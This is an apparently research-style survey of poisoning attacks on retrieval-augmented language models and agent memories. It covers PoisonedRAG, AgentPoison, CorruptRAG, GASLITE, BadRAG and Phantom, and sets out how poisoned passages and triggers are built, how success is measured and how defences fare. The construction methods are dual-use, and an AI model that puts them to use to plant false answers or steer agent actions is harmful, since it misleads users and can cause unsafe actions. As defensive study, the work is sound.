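# Memory Poisoning of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models: Uniqueness, Compactness and Coherence as Design Goals

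## How an AI system retrieves stored text, and who can write to the store

Memory poisoning is an attack on AI systems that fetch stored text before they answer or act. Many systems built on a large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to predict how a text continues) fetch passages or records from an outside store and give them to the model with the user's query. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The store may hold documents, and it may also hold the saved experiences of an agent (a system that uses a language model to choose actions and other software to carry them out). An attacker who can add a few entries to the store can try to make the system fetch them and give a false answer or take a harmful action.

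Two attacks from 2024 shaped most later work, and both exploit the way retrieval normally works. PoisonedRAG plants a false answer to a question the attacker chose in advance. AgentPoison plants bad examples that an agent retrieves whenever a query contains a certain short string, called the trigger.

### From query to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the design its name. Their knowledge store was a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, which they cut into 21 million passages of 100 words each. An embedder, a separate model, turned every passage into a vector: a list of numbers that one can picture as the coordinates of a point. Training shapes an embedder so that texts of similar meaning get nearby points. With the vectors in place, the system handles a query as follows:

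1. The embedder turns the query into a vector of the same kind.
2. The system computes a similarity score between the query's vector and the vectors in the store. (In a large store it uses a fast approximate search.)
3. It keeps the k entries with the highest scores. This is top-k retrieval, and k is usually small; Lewis and colleagues trained with 5 or 10.
4. It joins the text of those entries to the query in one prompt.
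5. The language model produces an answer from the prompt or, in an agent, an action that other software executes.

A common similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a query vector q and an entry vector e it is

cos(q, e) = (q₁e₁ + q₂e₂ + … + qₙeₙ) / (‖q‖ · ‖e‖)

The top line is the dot product of the two vectors, and ‖q‖ and ‖e‖ are their lengths. A score of 1 means that the vectors point the same way. Real embedders produce hundreds of numbers per text, but two are enough for an invented example. Suppose someone asks when the library closes on Friday, and the query's vector is (4, 3), with length 5. The store holds three entries:

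| Entry | Vector | Dot product with query | Length | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Friday opening hours | (3, 4) | 24 | 5 | 0.96 |
| B: weekend timetable | (1, 0) | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| C: renewing a library card | (0, 2) | 6 | 2 | 0.60 |

With k = 2 the system fetches A and B. An attacker then adds an entry P with the vector (12, 5). Its cosine is 63/65, or about 0.97, so the system fetches P and A, and B drops out of the prompt even though nobody deleted it. P only had to beat 0.80, the lowest score in the top two. The size of a store is poor protection by itself, because a million more entries on plumbing or tax law would be too far from the query to raise that score.

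Some systems rank by the dot product without dividing by the vectors' lengths. In the example, that would have put C ahead of B, since C has the longer vector. Others use keyword retrieval, which scores shared words and needs no embedder. Lewis and colleagues tried a keyword method, BM25, in place of their own retriever. It gave the best results on a fact-checking task but did much worse than their retriever on open questions, with 31.8% exact matches against 44.0% on a set of real search queries.

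Lewis and colleagues tested how far the store determines the answer, using 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They changed the store but not the language model. With the 2016 copy of Wikipedia as its store, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 copy it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When store and year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. They presented this as an advantage and described the store as "human-writable", a property that an attacker also needs. The store does not fully determine the answer, though. On one question set, the system was right in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer, so the model's own knowledge still plays a part, and a poisoned entry has to override it once retrieved.

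### Documents as evidence, experiences as examples

A model uses the passages in a document store as evidence for what it states. An agent's store, usually called its memory, is often structured differently. In the agents that Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) attacked with AgentPoison, each entry pairs a past query with its solution. The embedder compares the new query only with the stored queries, and the agent retrieves the highest-ranked pairs, including their solutions. (The paper's definition says "minimum" cosine similarity, but the sense requires the maximum.) This split helps an attacker, who can write the query to get the entry retrieved and the solution to influence the agent, instead of having to make one passage do both, as in a document store.

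The language model then receives the retrieved pairs as worked examples to imitate, so a poisoned entry can steer actions as well as answers. In EHRAgent, which lets clinicians question health records in plain language, the stored solutions are program code. In Agent-Driver, a driving agent, they are paths for the car. The code runs and the car follows the path, so an agent that copies a bad example can act on it without first forming a false belief about the world.

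Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured how strongly agents imitate retrieved records. They tested both of these agents and a third that detects network intrusions. The closer a new task was to the task in a retrieved record, the closer the agent's output was to the recorded output, a pattern they call experience-following. Similar tasks often have similar correct solutions, so this correlation alone is weaker evidence of imitation than it seems. A comparison on the driving agent gives stronger evidence. When Xiong and colleagues kept the same retrieved records but replaced the agent's own recorded paths with correct ones, performance improved at once, so the content of the examples itself made a difference.

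Their study also shows that bad records can accumulate by accident, without an attacker planting them. The driving agent succeeded in 40.5% of tests with a fixed memory of 180 correct records. When it saved everything it did, its memory grew to 2,125 records and its success rate fell to 32.5%. The agent retrieved records of its mistakes and made new mistakes based on them, which it also saved.

Some AI systems load stored memory without a similarity search. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested two agent systems in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*. OpenClaw fetches memory only when the agent calls a search tool, while HERMES loads its saved memory into the prompt at the start of each session. In a design like HERMES, a poisoned entry can reach the prompt without ranking highly in a search. The paper also distinguishes factual memory (preferences, policies, domain knowledge), experience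 memory (past actions and their outcomes) and procedural memory (reusable instructions for a task).

### Training-data poisoning and prompt injection

An older kind of poisoning targets a model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included malicious documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Such an attack has to take place before or during training, and its effect is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

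Poisoning a store changes no weights. It can take effect as soon as the entry is indexed, and deleting the entry removes it from later retrievals. But the findings of Xiong and colleagues imply that an agent may have saved new records that imitate the bad entry before an operator deletes it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) argue in *PoisonedRAG* that the store is also the easier target, because compromising a model or an embedder from a large company is hard. The low document count in Souly and colleagues' experiments weakens that argument somewhat, but an attacker who targets the store still does not have to wait for a training run.

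The distinction from prompt injection is less clear. In prompt injection, an attacker slips instructions into text that a model will process, such as a web page or an email. Zou and colleagues distinguish their attack from this because their poisoned texts contain false knowledge rather than commands, and must be retrieved to have any effect. Dash and colleagues stress that an injected prompt must be present every time, whereas one successful write to memory can influence many later sessions. The US standards institute NIST (2025) nevertheless classifies "knowledge base poisoning" as indirect prompt injection and names PoisonedRAG as the example. This is correct by NIST's criterion, which is that a third party controls a resource the system draws on. Under either label, two practical differences remain, which are that the poisoned text must first rank among the top k (where the system ranks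 at all) and that it stays in the store afterwards.

### What the attacker can write, know and aim at

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker can do and wants to achieve. Results on store poisoning are hard to compare without knowing three parts of the threat model: what the attacker can write, what the attacker knows about the embedder and the language model, and whether the target is a fixed question or any query that contains a trigger.

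Zou and colleagues assume that the attacker can add a few texts per target question but cannot read the rest of the store. Such an attacker might edit Wikipedia, publish a website that the store's operator collects, or work inside the company that owns the store. An earlier study they cite conservatively estimated that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. AgentPoison also assumes that the attacker can insert a few entries, but directly into an agent's memory. Dash and colleagues criticise this assumption because it is a larger one when the memory is private. Their own attacker has no access to the memory and can only place text where the agent will come across it while working, in the hope that the agent saves it.

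An attacker has "white-box" access to a component if they can inspect its internals and "black-box" access if they cannot. In PoisonedRAG, the two terms refer only to the retriever. The attacker never has access to the target system's language model, and in the black-box setting cannot even send test queries to the retriever, which is stricter than "black-box" often implies. The white-box setting is still realistic because many systems use embedders that anyone can download. AgentPoison needs white-box access to an embedder to construct its trigger, though Chen and colleagues found that triggers made for one embedder often work on others. One of AgentPoison's constraints also involves the probability that the language model will produce the target action, which an attacker without access to the model's internals has to estimate from sampled outputs.

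The attacker's target determines where the poisoned entries should lie. For a fixed question, the attacker knows roughly which point in the embedding space they should be near. An attacker who targets any query containing a trigger doesn't know the rest of the query, so the trigger has to outweigh it. Unlike the fixed-question attack, the trigger attack also requires someone to put the trigger into a query. This may be the attacker, acting as a user, or a user who copies text from a source the attacker controls.

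### Measures of success

The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of tests in which the attack achieves its goal. In PoisonedRAG, each test is a target question, and the attack succeeds if the system's answer contains the attacker's answer as a string. Zou and colleagues compared this string matching with human judgment. On one dataset, with the black-box attack, string matching gave an ASR of 97% for both GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, while human judges gave 92% for GPT-4 and 98% for PaLM 2. Zou and colleagues measure retrieval separately, by precision (the share of the k retrieved texts that are poisoned) and recall (the share of the poisoned texts that the system retrieves). Precision and recall are equal in their default set-up because it has five poisoned texts per question and k = 5.

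For agents, Chen and colleagues divide the attack into stages and add a measure of side effects:

- **ASR-r** is the share of queries with the trigger for which all the retrieved entries are poisoned.
- **ASR-a** is the share of those successful retrievals after which the agent generates the target action, such as a sudden stop.
- **ASR-t** is the share of tests that end in the intended effect on the world, such as a collision.
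- **Clean accuracy** is the share of queries without the trigger that the poisoned system still handles correctly.

Suppose 200 queries contain the trigger. If all retrieved entries are poisoned in 160 cases, ASR-r is 80%. If the agent generates the target action in 120 of those 160, ASR-a is 75%. If 100 of the 200 runs end in a collision, ASR-t is 50%. ASR-t may differ from the product of the other two because a sudden stop does not always cause a collision, and a mixture of poisoned and clean examples may sometimes cause one. ASR-r is stricter than the retrieval goal AgentPoison optimises, which requires at least one poisoned entry among the k. In the library example, where the system fetched P and A, the attacker would have met that goal but scored zero on ASR-r.

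Clean accuracy is hard to interpret without the same system's accuracy before the attack, because the difference between the two is the damage an operator might notice. Dash and colleagues use "ASR" for the share of tests in which the malicious instruction gets into memory, and measure its influence on a later session under another name, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of Chen and colleagues.

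One more quantity recurs, as a measure of how natural a text is. Perplexity expresses how surprising a text is to a given language model. If the text has T tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns each token tᵢ a probability p given the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

A text has a perplexity of 20 if the model gives every token in it a probability of 1/20. Perplexity is usually low for fluent prose and high for strings of random characters, but it depends on the model used to measure it, so figures from different papers are not directly comparable. Souly and colleagues measured the perplexity of their poisoned models' output, and treated a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a sign of visibly broken text. In attacks on a store, a defender can instead measure the input and reject queries or entries whose perplexity exceeds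 a threshold. An attacker who expects this can look for a trigger that keeps the perplexity below that threshold.

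## PoisonedRAG: making a system give a false answer to a chosen question

In Zou and colleagues' example of PoisonedRAG, a user asks who the CEO of OpenAI is and gets the attacker's answer, Tim Cook. The attack has since become a standard test for defences. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against store poisoning and found that at least eight used poisoned texts built with PoisonedRAG's method.

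### Two conditions from one objective

Suppose the attacker has M target questions Q₁, …, Q_M and wants the answer Rᵢ to question Qᵢ. D is the knowledge store, and Γ is the set of poisoned texts, with N texts for each question. After the attack, the system retrieves from the combined store D ∪ Γ. If E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) stands for the k texts that it retrieves for question Qᵢ, the attacker is looking for the Γ that maximises

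(1/M) · Σᵢ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the language model's answer is the target answer, and 0 otherwise. The whole expression is therefore the ASR over the M questions.

The attacker cannot solve this directly, because without access to D or the target's language model they cannot even compute the expression for a given Γ. Zou and colleagues therefore consider one question Q and one poisoned text P at a time, and ask what conditions P must meet to help the attack.

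The retrieval condition is that P must be in E(Q; D ∪ Γ), because a text outside the top k never reaches the language model and so cannot change its answer. To meet this condition, the embedder must give P a vector similar to the question's.

The equality inside the brackets gives the generation condition, which requires the language model to answer R once P is in the prompt. The attacker doesn't know which other texts will be there, so Zou and colleagues simplify the condition to require that the model answer R when P is the only text it is given. They expect a text that passes this test to also push the answer towards R when it appears among other texts.

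PoisonedRAG calls both the retrieval condition and the generation condition necessary. The retrieval condition is, because at least one poisoned text has to be retrieved for the attack to work. The generation condition is closer to a rule of thumb. Several texts together might make a model give the false answer even if none would alone, and a text that works alone can still fail when clean texts are retrieved with it. The rule is useful because an attacker can check it on any language model, without access to the one under attack.

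### Splitting the text in two

A passage that meets one of the two conditions can fail the other. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, so an attacker who adds a copy of the question to the store is almost sure to have it retrieved, but the copy contains no answer. A passage that argues well for the false answer may use different words from the question and spend most of its length on details that the question doesn't mention. Its vector may then be too far from the question's for the passage to rank in the top k.

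Zou and colleagues build the poisoned text from two parts, P = S ⊕ I, where ⊕ means that one text follows the other. The attacker first writes I to meet the generation condition, then chooses S so that the combined text also meets the retrieval condition without spoiling the effect of I.

A language model writes I, a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer. The attacker then gives I to a language model as its only context and asks the target question. If the answer is not R, the attacker generates a new passage and tests again, up to 50 times. GPT-4 needed an average of 1.2 to 2.7 queries per text, depending on the dataset, and ASR was already high when Zou and colleagues allowed only one attempt. The black-box attack also worked when Llama 2 7B, a small open model, wrote the passages. It succeeded on 92% of questions in one dataset and 79% in another, although the model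 needed two worked examples in its prompt.

The two versions of the attack differ only in S. In the black-box version, where the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, S is the target question. This needs no optimisation, and placing the question before a passage does not contradict the passage.

In the white-box version, the attacker can inspect the embedders and searches for a better opening:

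S = argmax over S′ of Sim( f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ ⊕ I) )

Here f_Q turns questions into vectors, f_T does the same for stored texts (some retrievers use a single embedder for both), and Sim is the similarity score. The search starts with the question as S′ and replaces words where the embedder's gradients indicate that a different word would raise the score. By default, Zou and colleagues used an existing method called HotFlip, which took about 26 seconds per text and tends to leave a garbled opening before a fluent passage. TextFooler, which swaps in synonyms, keeps the opening readable, but it took more than twice as long and was slightly less successful on two of the three datasets.

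### Results on the language models of 2023

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three sets of questions, each with its own knowledge store. Natural Questions (NQ) has a store of 2.7 million texts from Wikipedia. HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from more than one article, has 5.2 million texts, also from Wikipedia. MS-MARCO has 8.8 million texts from web pages. For each dataset, they selected 100 target questions with short factual answers, in 10 random draws of 10 questions without reusing any. GPT-4 proposed a false answer to each question, and the researchers checked by hand that it was not the true one.

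The default system used the Contriever embedder, ranked texts by dot product, and retrieved k = 5 texts. The attacker added N = 5 poisoned texts per question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the black-box attack reached an ASR of 97% on NQ, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. Across all eight language models in the study, the black-box ASR ranged from 88% to 99%.

White-box access improved retrieval but did not reliably raise the ASR. The white-box attack reached only 94% on HotpotQA with PaLM 2. On MS-MARCO with Llama 2 13B, it reached 74%, compared with 91% for the black-box version. Zou and colleagues suspect that HotFlip's changes slightly damage the meaning of the text, and that an intact question at the start also helps satisfy the generation condition. If so, the effects of S and I are less separate than the formula suggests.

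The size of the store made little difference. When Zou and colleagues used a copy of Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages, the black-box attack had success rates between 94% and 100% on the same questions. The poisoned texts also had little effect on other questions. Of 1,000 untargeted NQ questions, 0.3% retrieved a poisoned text in the black-box setting, and none got a different answer because of it. In the white-box setting, 0.9% retrieved a poisoned text and 0.4% got a different answer. An operator who checks a random sample of answers would probably not notice the attack.

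The headline numbers depend partly on the system's original accuracy and on how successes were counted. Before the attack, the system answered 70% of the target questions correctly on NQ, 80% on HotpotQA and 83% on MS-MARCO, so some of the successes replaced one wrong answer with another. String matching also counts any answer containing the target string as a success, even if the answer rejects the false claim. In an example from Zou and colleagues, GPT-4 replied that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe, but that Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it in reality. This counted as a success. GPT-4 took the alternate universe from the poisoned text, because the model that wrote the text had set the false claim in an imaginary world. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) also distinguish answers that mention the target from those that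 endorse it, and found that the choice of criterion can change which defence performs best.

PaLM 2, GPT-4 and Llama 2 are now old models, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) provides some evidence on newer ones. It tested a version of PoisonedRAG on eight language models, with one poisoned text instead of five and the same embedder and k = 5. It kept only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack, so the results exclude cases where one wrong answer replaced another. It also used string matching.

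| Language model | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 73% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 44% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 66% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 46% | 30% |

The attack was most successful on the small open model. Resistance did not improve steadily across the OpenAI models in the table, since GPT-4o resisted better than both of its successors. A single false text still changed GPT-5.5's answer in 30% to 46% of cases. The figures from Zhurekbay and colleagues do not show how five texts would affect these models. CorruptRAG and other later attacks also work with one text per question.

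### What happens when one condition fails

To check that both conditions matter, Zou and colleagues compared PoisonedRAG with attacks that meet only one of them. In each case the attacker added five texts per question, and PaLM 2 gave the answers. Each cell shows the share of the five retrieved texts that came from the attacker, followed by the ASR.

| What the attacker adds | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
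|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone (S) | 100% / 3% | 100% / 6% | 100% / 2% |
| The false text alone (I) | 48% / 69% | 99% / 100% | 36% / 57% |
| A GCG string | 0% / 2% | 0% / 1% | 0% / 2% |
| A command to give the false answer | 73% / 62% | 99% / 93% | 75% / 71% |
| Question and false text (black-box PoisonedRAG) | 96% / 97% | 100% / 99% | 89% / 91% |

On NQ, the system always retrieved the copies of the question but gave the target answer only 3% of the time. An earlier attack by Zhong and colleagues, which makes meaningless text rank highly for many questions at once, failed similarly, with 99% retrieval and 1% success. Both results are good evidence for the generation condition.

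GCG is a method for finding strings that make a language model produce a chosen output. Zou and colleagues used it to look for strings that would make Vicuna 7B, an open model, give the false answer. The retriever never ranked these strings in the top five, so PaLM 2 never received them. The test gives little evidence of how they would have performed if retrieved, because strings optimised for Vicuna might not have affected PaLM 2.

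The false text alone is a better test of the retrieval condition, because the same passages work very well when the question is placed before them. Without the question, the share of poisoned texts among those retrieved on NQ fell from 96% to 48%, and the ASR fell from 97% to 69%. The ASR can be higher than the share of poisoned texts because that share is an average over the five retrieved texts in the prompt, and an attack can succeed when only one or two of them are poisoned.

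On HotpotQA, however, the false text alone was retrieved almost every time and succeeded on all 100 questions, one more than the full attack. So the results support the need for both conditions, but a fluent passage on the right topic sometimes meets both without S. How often this happens seems to depend on the set-up. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from the original PoisonedRAG texts, 93% still ranked high enough for retrieval in their system.

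The command in the table is a prompt injection that tells the model which answer to give to the target question. It contains the question, so it often ranks well in retrieval, and it reached 62% on NQ. It did worse than PoisonedRAG there partly because it was retrieved less reliably, so the comparison doesn't show that false knowledge is more effective than a command at changing a model's answer.

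### Why clean texts in the prompt weaken the attack

With N = 5 and k = 5, the poisoned texts can fill the whole prompt. They usually did, so the headline results describe a model that was given little or no evidence for the true answer. When k exceeds N, at least k − N of the retrieved texts must be clean, so with N = 5 and k = 10 the attacker can supply at most half of the evidence. Zou and colleagues found that ASR stayed high while k was at most N and fell as k grew larger. The system still retrieved almost all the poisoned texts, so ASR fell because of the clean texts retrieved with them.

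Another experiment measured this effect directly. Zou and colleagues kept k at 5 and varied how many of the five texts were poisoned. These are the success rates of the black-box attack:

| Poisoned texts among the five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

One poisoned text among four clean ones succeeded about half the time, though it would almost always fail if the model simply chose the answer that most of the texts supported. A likely reason is that many clean texts are on the right topic but don't contain the answer, while the poisoned text answers the question directly. The system's accuracy before the attack fits this explanation, since PaLM 2 did not answer 30% of the NQ questions correctly even when all the texts were clean.

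In the last column, where all five texts were poisoned, the attack almost never failed, so most of the failures in the main experiment probably come from clean texts that made it into the top five. Zou and colleagues describe one such case, in which a clean passage named the true author of a Christmas carol and GPT-4 followed it. They also found a different kind of failure, in which the poisoned text itself contained the correct answer. A passage meant to give the acetate ion a false name also mentioned its usual name, and GPT-3.5 answered with the usual one.

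Retrieving more texts is a possible defence, which Zou and colleagues call knowledge expansion, but the black-box attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions when the system retrieved 50 texts per question.

### Systems that check their evidence, and an agent

Zou and colleagues also attacked two designs that do more than pass retrieved texts to a model. Self-RAG uses a language model specially trained to decide when to rely on retrieved text and to criticise its own drafts. CRAG adds a small model that rates the retrieved texts on qualities such as relevance to the question. The third target was an agent built with ReAct, a framework in which a language model alternates between reasoning steps and actions. In this test the agent could search the store or finish with an answer. The table compares black-box success rates for these three systems and the basic one.

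| System | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic RAG with PaLM 2 | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| Self-RAG | 77% | 87% | 73% |
| CRAG | 78% | 76% | 74% |
| ReAct agent | 72% | 58% | 52% |

Retrieval of the poisoned texts was exactly as high for Self-RAG and CRAG as for the basic system, so the whole drop happened after retrieval. The drop was modest. Zou and colleagues explain that the poisoned texts are relevant to the question, so a check for relevance gives little reason to reject them. Part of the drop may also be unrelated to checking, because Self-RAG uses its own language model, which may differ from PaLM 2 in how readily it follows a false passage.

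The agent resisted best, though more than half of the attacks on it still succeeded. Zou and colleagues do not explain its greater resistance. One plausible cause is that a ReAct agent writes its own search queries. In their example, a question about the number of episodes in a season of *Chicago Fire* becomes a search for the programme and the season. The poisoned text starts with the full question, so it may match such a short query less closely. The agent can also search several times, and each search is another chance to retrieve clean texts. The paper gives no retrieval figures for the agent, so it is unclear which of the two conditions failed more often.

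### Paraphrasing, duplicate filtering and perplexity

The black-box attack puts the exact target question into the poisoned text, so paraphrasing the question before the search might weaken the attack. Zou and colleagues tested this defence by having GPT-4 write five paraphrases of each target question, then using each paraphrase to search for texts and generate an answer.

| Dataset | Retrieval before | Retrieval after | ASR before | ASR after |
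|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 96% | 83% | 97% | 87% |
| HotpotQA | 100% | 100% | 99% | 93% |
| MS-MARCO | 89% | 70% | 91% | 79% |

A faithful paraphrase keeps a question's meaning and roughly its vector, so a large effect would have been surprising. Zhurekbay and colleagues found much the same with one poisoned text and newer models. On GPT-5.2, for example, paraphrasing lowered the ASR from 55% to 50% on NQ and raised it from 66% to 67% on HotpotQA. Real users won't phrase a question exactly as the attacker expected, but these results suggest that the attack can still work.

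Filtering out duplicates did not change the ASR. Zou and colleagues computed a hash, or digital fingerprint, of every text in the store and removed texts with identical hashes. The language model had written a different passage each time, so no two poisoned texts were identical. This result only rules out a filter for exact copies. The five black-box texts for a question all start with the same sentence, so a filter for repeated openings could have detected them.

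The last detection test in PoisonedRAG compared the perplexity of clean and poisoned texts. Any threshold low enough to catch most of the poisoned texts would also have flagged a large share of the clean ones. The paper attributes this to GPT-4's fluent prose and to the target question also being ordinary text. The white-box texts, with their garbled openings, were only slightly easier to detect.

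Zou and colleagues write that they used "the cl100k_base model from OpenAI tiktoken" to calculate perplexity in this test. But cl100k_base is a tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens and numbers them. It doesn't produce the token probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. Some language model must have supplied these, or else the quantity in their graphs is not perplexity in the usual sense. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes the same defence using Llama 2 to score the texts.

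A later test supports the original conclusion for the black-box attack. Kumar and Sahaym used GPT-2, a small language model that does give probabilities, to score how surprising the published PoisonedRAG texts for NQ were. They set the filter's threshold at the 99th percentile of scores for clean retrieved texts, so that it would wrongly flag about 1% of them. A random poisoned text with its question at the start scored higher than a random clean text about 77% of the time. But the clean texts' scores varied so much that the filter missed every poisoned text, with or without the question.

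The white-box result is harder to trust. Perplexity should detect a garbled opening, and Kumar and Sahaym summarise the prevailing view as being that it detects strings made with gradients but misses fluent ones. The graphs of Zou and colleagues show almost no such difference, and without knowing which model produced the scores, we cannot tell whether this is due to the attack or a measurement error. Even for fluent texts, the outcome depends on the material. When Kumar and Sahaym used PoisonedRAG's template to generate poisoned texts for a medical store, the perplexity filter missed only 6% of them.

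## Later attacks: fewer poisoned texts, more questions, other kinds of store

PoisonedRAG plants five texts for each question and requires the attacker to know the question in advance. Most later attacks relax one of these requirements or apply the method to another kind of store. Their published success rates are often high, but many fall sharply when researchers change the store, the similarity score or the system's design.

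### One poisoned text per question

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that PoisonedRAG works only when the retrieved texts include more poisoned ones than correct ones. Planting that many texts takes effort and makes detection more likely. To see how many correct texts an attacker has to outnumber, they had GPT-4o-mini judge the top five texts for each of 50 NQ questions. For most questions, fewer than three supported the correct answer.

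CorruptRAG adds one poisoned text per question. The text still starts with the target question so that it will be retrieved, but the part meant to persuade the model is different. Because the text may appear in the prompt with four clean ones, it is written to discredit them. It presents the correct answer as outdated and the attacker's answer as confirmed by newer information, since language models tend to favor information that seems recent. One version uses a fixed template. In the other, a language model rewrites the template as an ordinary-looking passage of about 30 words, which is meant to affect related questions too. Unlike PoisonedRAG, both versions require the attacker to know the correct answer, but the attacker can usually get it by asking the system the question before the attack.

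Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks on four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, with one poisoned text per question and k = 5. The table gives the lowest and highest ASR across the four models.

| Attack with one text | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 52–69% | 60–83% | 55–69% |
| A command to give the false answer | 67–85% | 78–95% | 64–87% |
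| CorruptRAG, template | 89–97% | 84–98% | 85–94% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 85–95% | 89–97% | 86–96% |

The system almost always retrieved the poisoned text in both PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG, so CorruptRAG's advantage comes from the generation condition. PoisonedRAG works better when most of the retrieved texts are poisoned, but the results contradict the claim that it works only then. One PoisonedRAG text succeeded more than half the time here, and Zou and colleagues found about the same with one poisoned text among five.

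It is debatable whether CorruptRAG's text is a disguised command. Zhang and colleagues say it is not, and tested this by having a language model look for injected instructions. The model caught 95% of the texts that contained a command but only 10% of CorruptRAG's. However, CorruptRAG's text comments on the other texts in the prompt, which an ordinary false passage would not do, so a detector built to look for such comments might catch more of them.

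### One passage for many questions

In 2023, Zhong and colleagues had already produced meaningless passages that ranked highly for many questions, even though the attacker did not know exactly how the questions would be worded. But the passages contain no message, so they do not control the answer.

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2025), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, add the missing message. A GASLITE passage starts with the attacker's text, which stays fixed, and ends with a string optimised for retrieval. They call this string a trigger, although it is in the stored passage, not the query. The attacker can inspect the embedder but cannot read the store. They consider an attacker who knows the exact questions, one who knows only their topic and has some sample questions, and one who has sample questions on all sorts of topics. They focus on the second case, because someone spreading a rumour about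 a public figure can't predict how people will phrase their questions.

The attacker wants to maximise the probability that a question drawn from the target group retrieves at least one poisoned passage. This depends on the other texts in the store, which the attacker can't see. GASLITE therefore maximises the average similarity between the passage p and a sample Q of questions. If f(·) is the vector that the embedder gives to a text, then

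(1/|Q|) · Σ f(q) · f(p) = c · f(p), where c = (1/|Q|) · Σ f(q)

and both sums run over the questions q in Q. The point c is the centroid, or average position, of the questions. The equation holds because the average of several dot products with the same vector equals the dot product with the average. An attack on many questions thus becomes a search for text whose vector points towards a single known point.

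The more spread out the questions are, the less well this can work. If all vectors have length 1, the highest possible average similarity equals the length of c. For example, two questions with the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have the centroid (0.8, 0.4), with length 0.89, and a passage pointing in that direction has a similarity of 0.89 to both. If the second question is at (−0.6, 0.8) instead, the centroid is (0.2, 0.4), and the best compromise has a similarity of only 0.45 to each. Clean passages about either question would probably outrank it. An attacker with several passages can avoid such compromises by sorting the sample into clusters of similar questions and aiming one passage at the centroid of each.

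The experiments, on nine embedders, are consistent with this. By adding passages amounting to at most 0.0001% of the store, Ben-Tov and Sharif got poisoned passages into the top results for most questions on a single topic, including questions outside the attacker's sample. In a store as large as MS-MARCO's, that would be about nine passages. When the attack targeted one known question, its passage consistently ranked first. Targeting questions on all sorts of topics required a much larger share of the store. These results measure retrieval, not how often the message would change an answer.

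Some embedders were much easier to attack than others, and Ben-Tov and Sharif link this to two properties. The first is the similarity score. Models that use the dot product were more vulnerable than those that use cosine. The dot product grows with the length of the vectors, so a passage with a very long vector can score highly for any question whose vector points in roughly the same direction.

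The other property is anisotropy, the tendency of an embedder's vectors to crowd into one part of the space. In a crowded space, even unrelated questions have a long centroid, and one passage can be close to many of them. This explanation is incomplete because clean passages would also lie closer to the questions. The finding is a correlation across nine models, so some other difference between them could be responsible.

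Contriever, the default embedder in both PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG, turned out to be unusually vulnerable, mainly to passages optimised for a particular embedder. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a 2025 comparison of 13 attacks and 7 defences, tested three embedders on NQ, including Contriever and ANCE. Black-box PoisonedRAG, which simply copies the question, supplied 96% of the retrieved texts with Contriever and 100% with ANCE. For a version of AgentPoison adapted to document stores, the share fell from 100% with Contriever to 45% with ANCE.

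### Ordinary words as triggers

AgentPoison's trigger is an optimised string that someone has to add to the query. BadRAG and Phantom, two 2024 attacks on document stores, use a trigger that the attacker chooses in advance. It can be an ordinary word, such as a company's name, that users will type on their own.

With a fixed trigger, the attacker cannot control where the queries containing it lie in the embedding space. BadRAG and Phantom therefore optimise part of the stored passage so that the passage is close to queries with the trigger and far from queries without it. BadRAG combines these aims with a contrastive loss, which scores the passage's similarity to one set of queries relative to the other, while Phantom uses the difference between the two similarities. The rest of the passage produces the behaviour the attacker wants. In BadRAG, it is written to set off the model's safety training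 so that the model refuses to answer.

The 2025 benchmark tested whether both attacks could make a system reply that it doesn't know the answer. The result depended almost entirely on the similarity score:

| Dataset | BadRAG, cosine | BadRAG, dot product | Phantom, cosine | Phantom, dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 35% | 81% | 0% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 30% | 77% | 0% | 97% |
| MS-MARCO | 6% | 72% | 0% | 97% |

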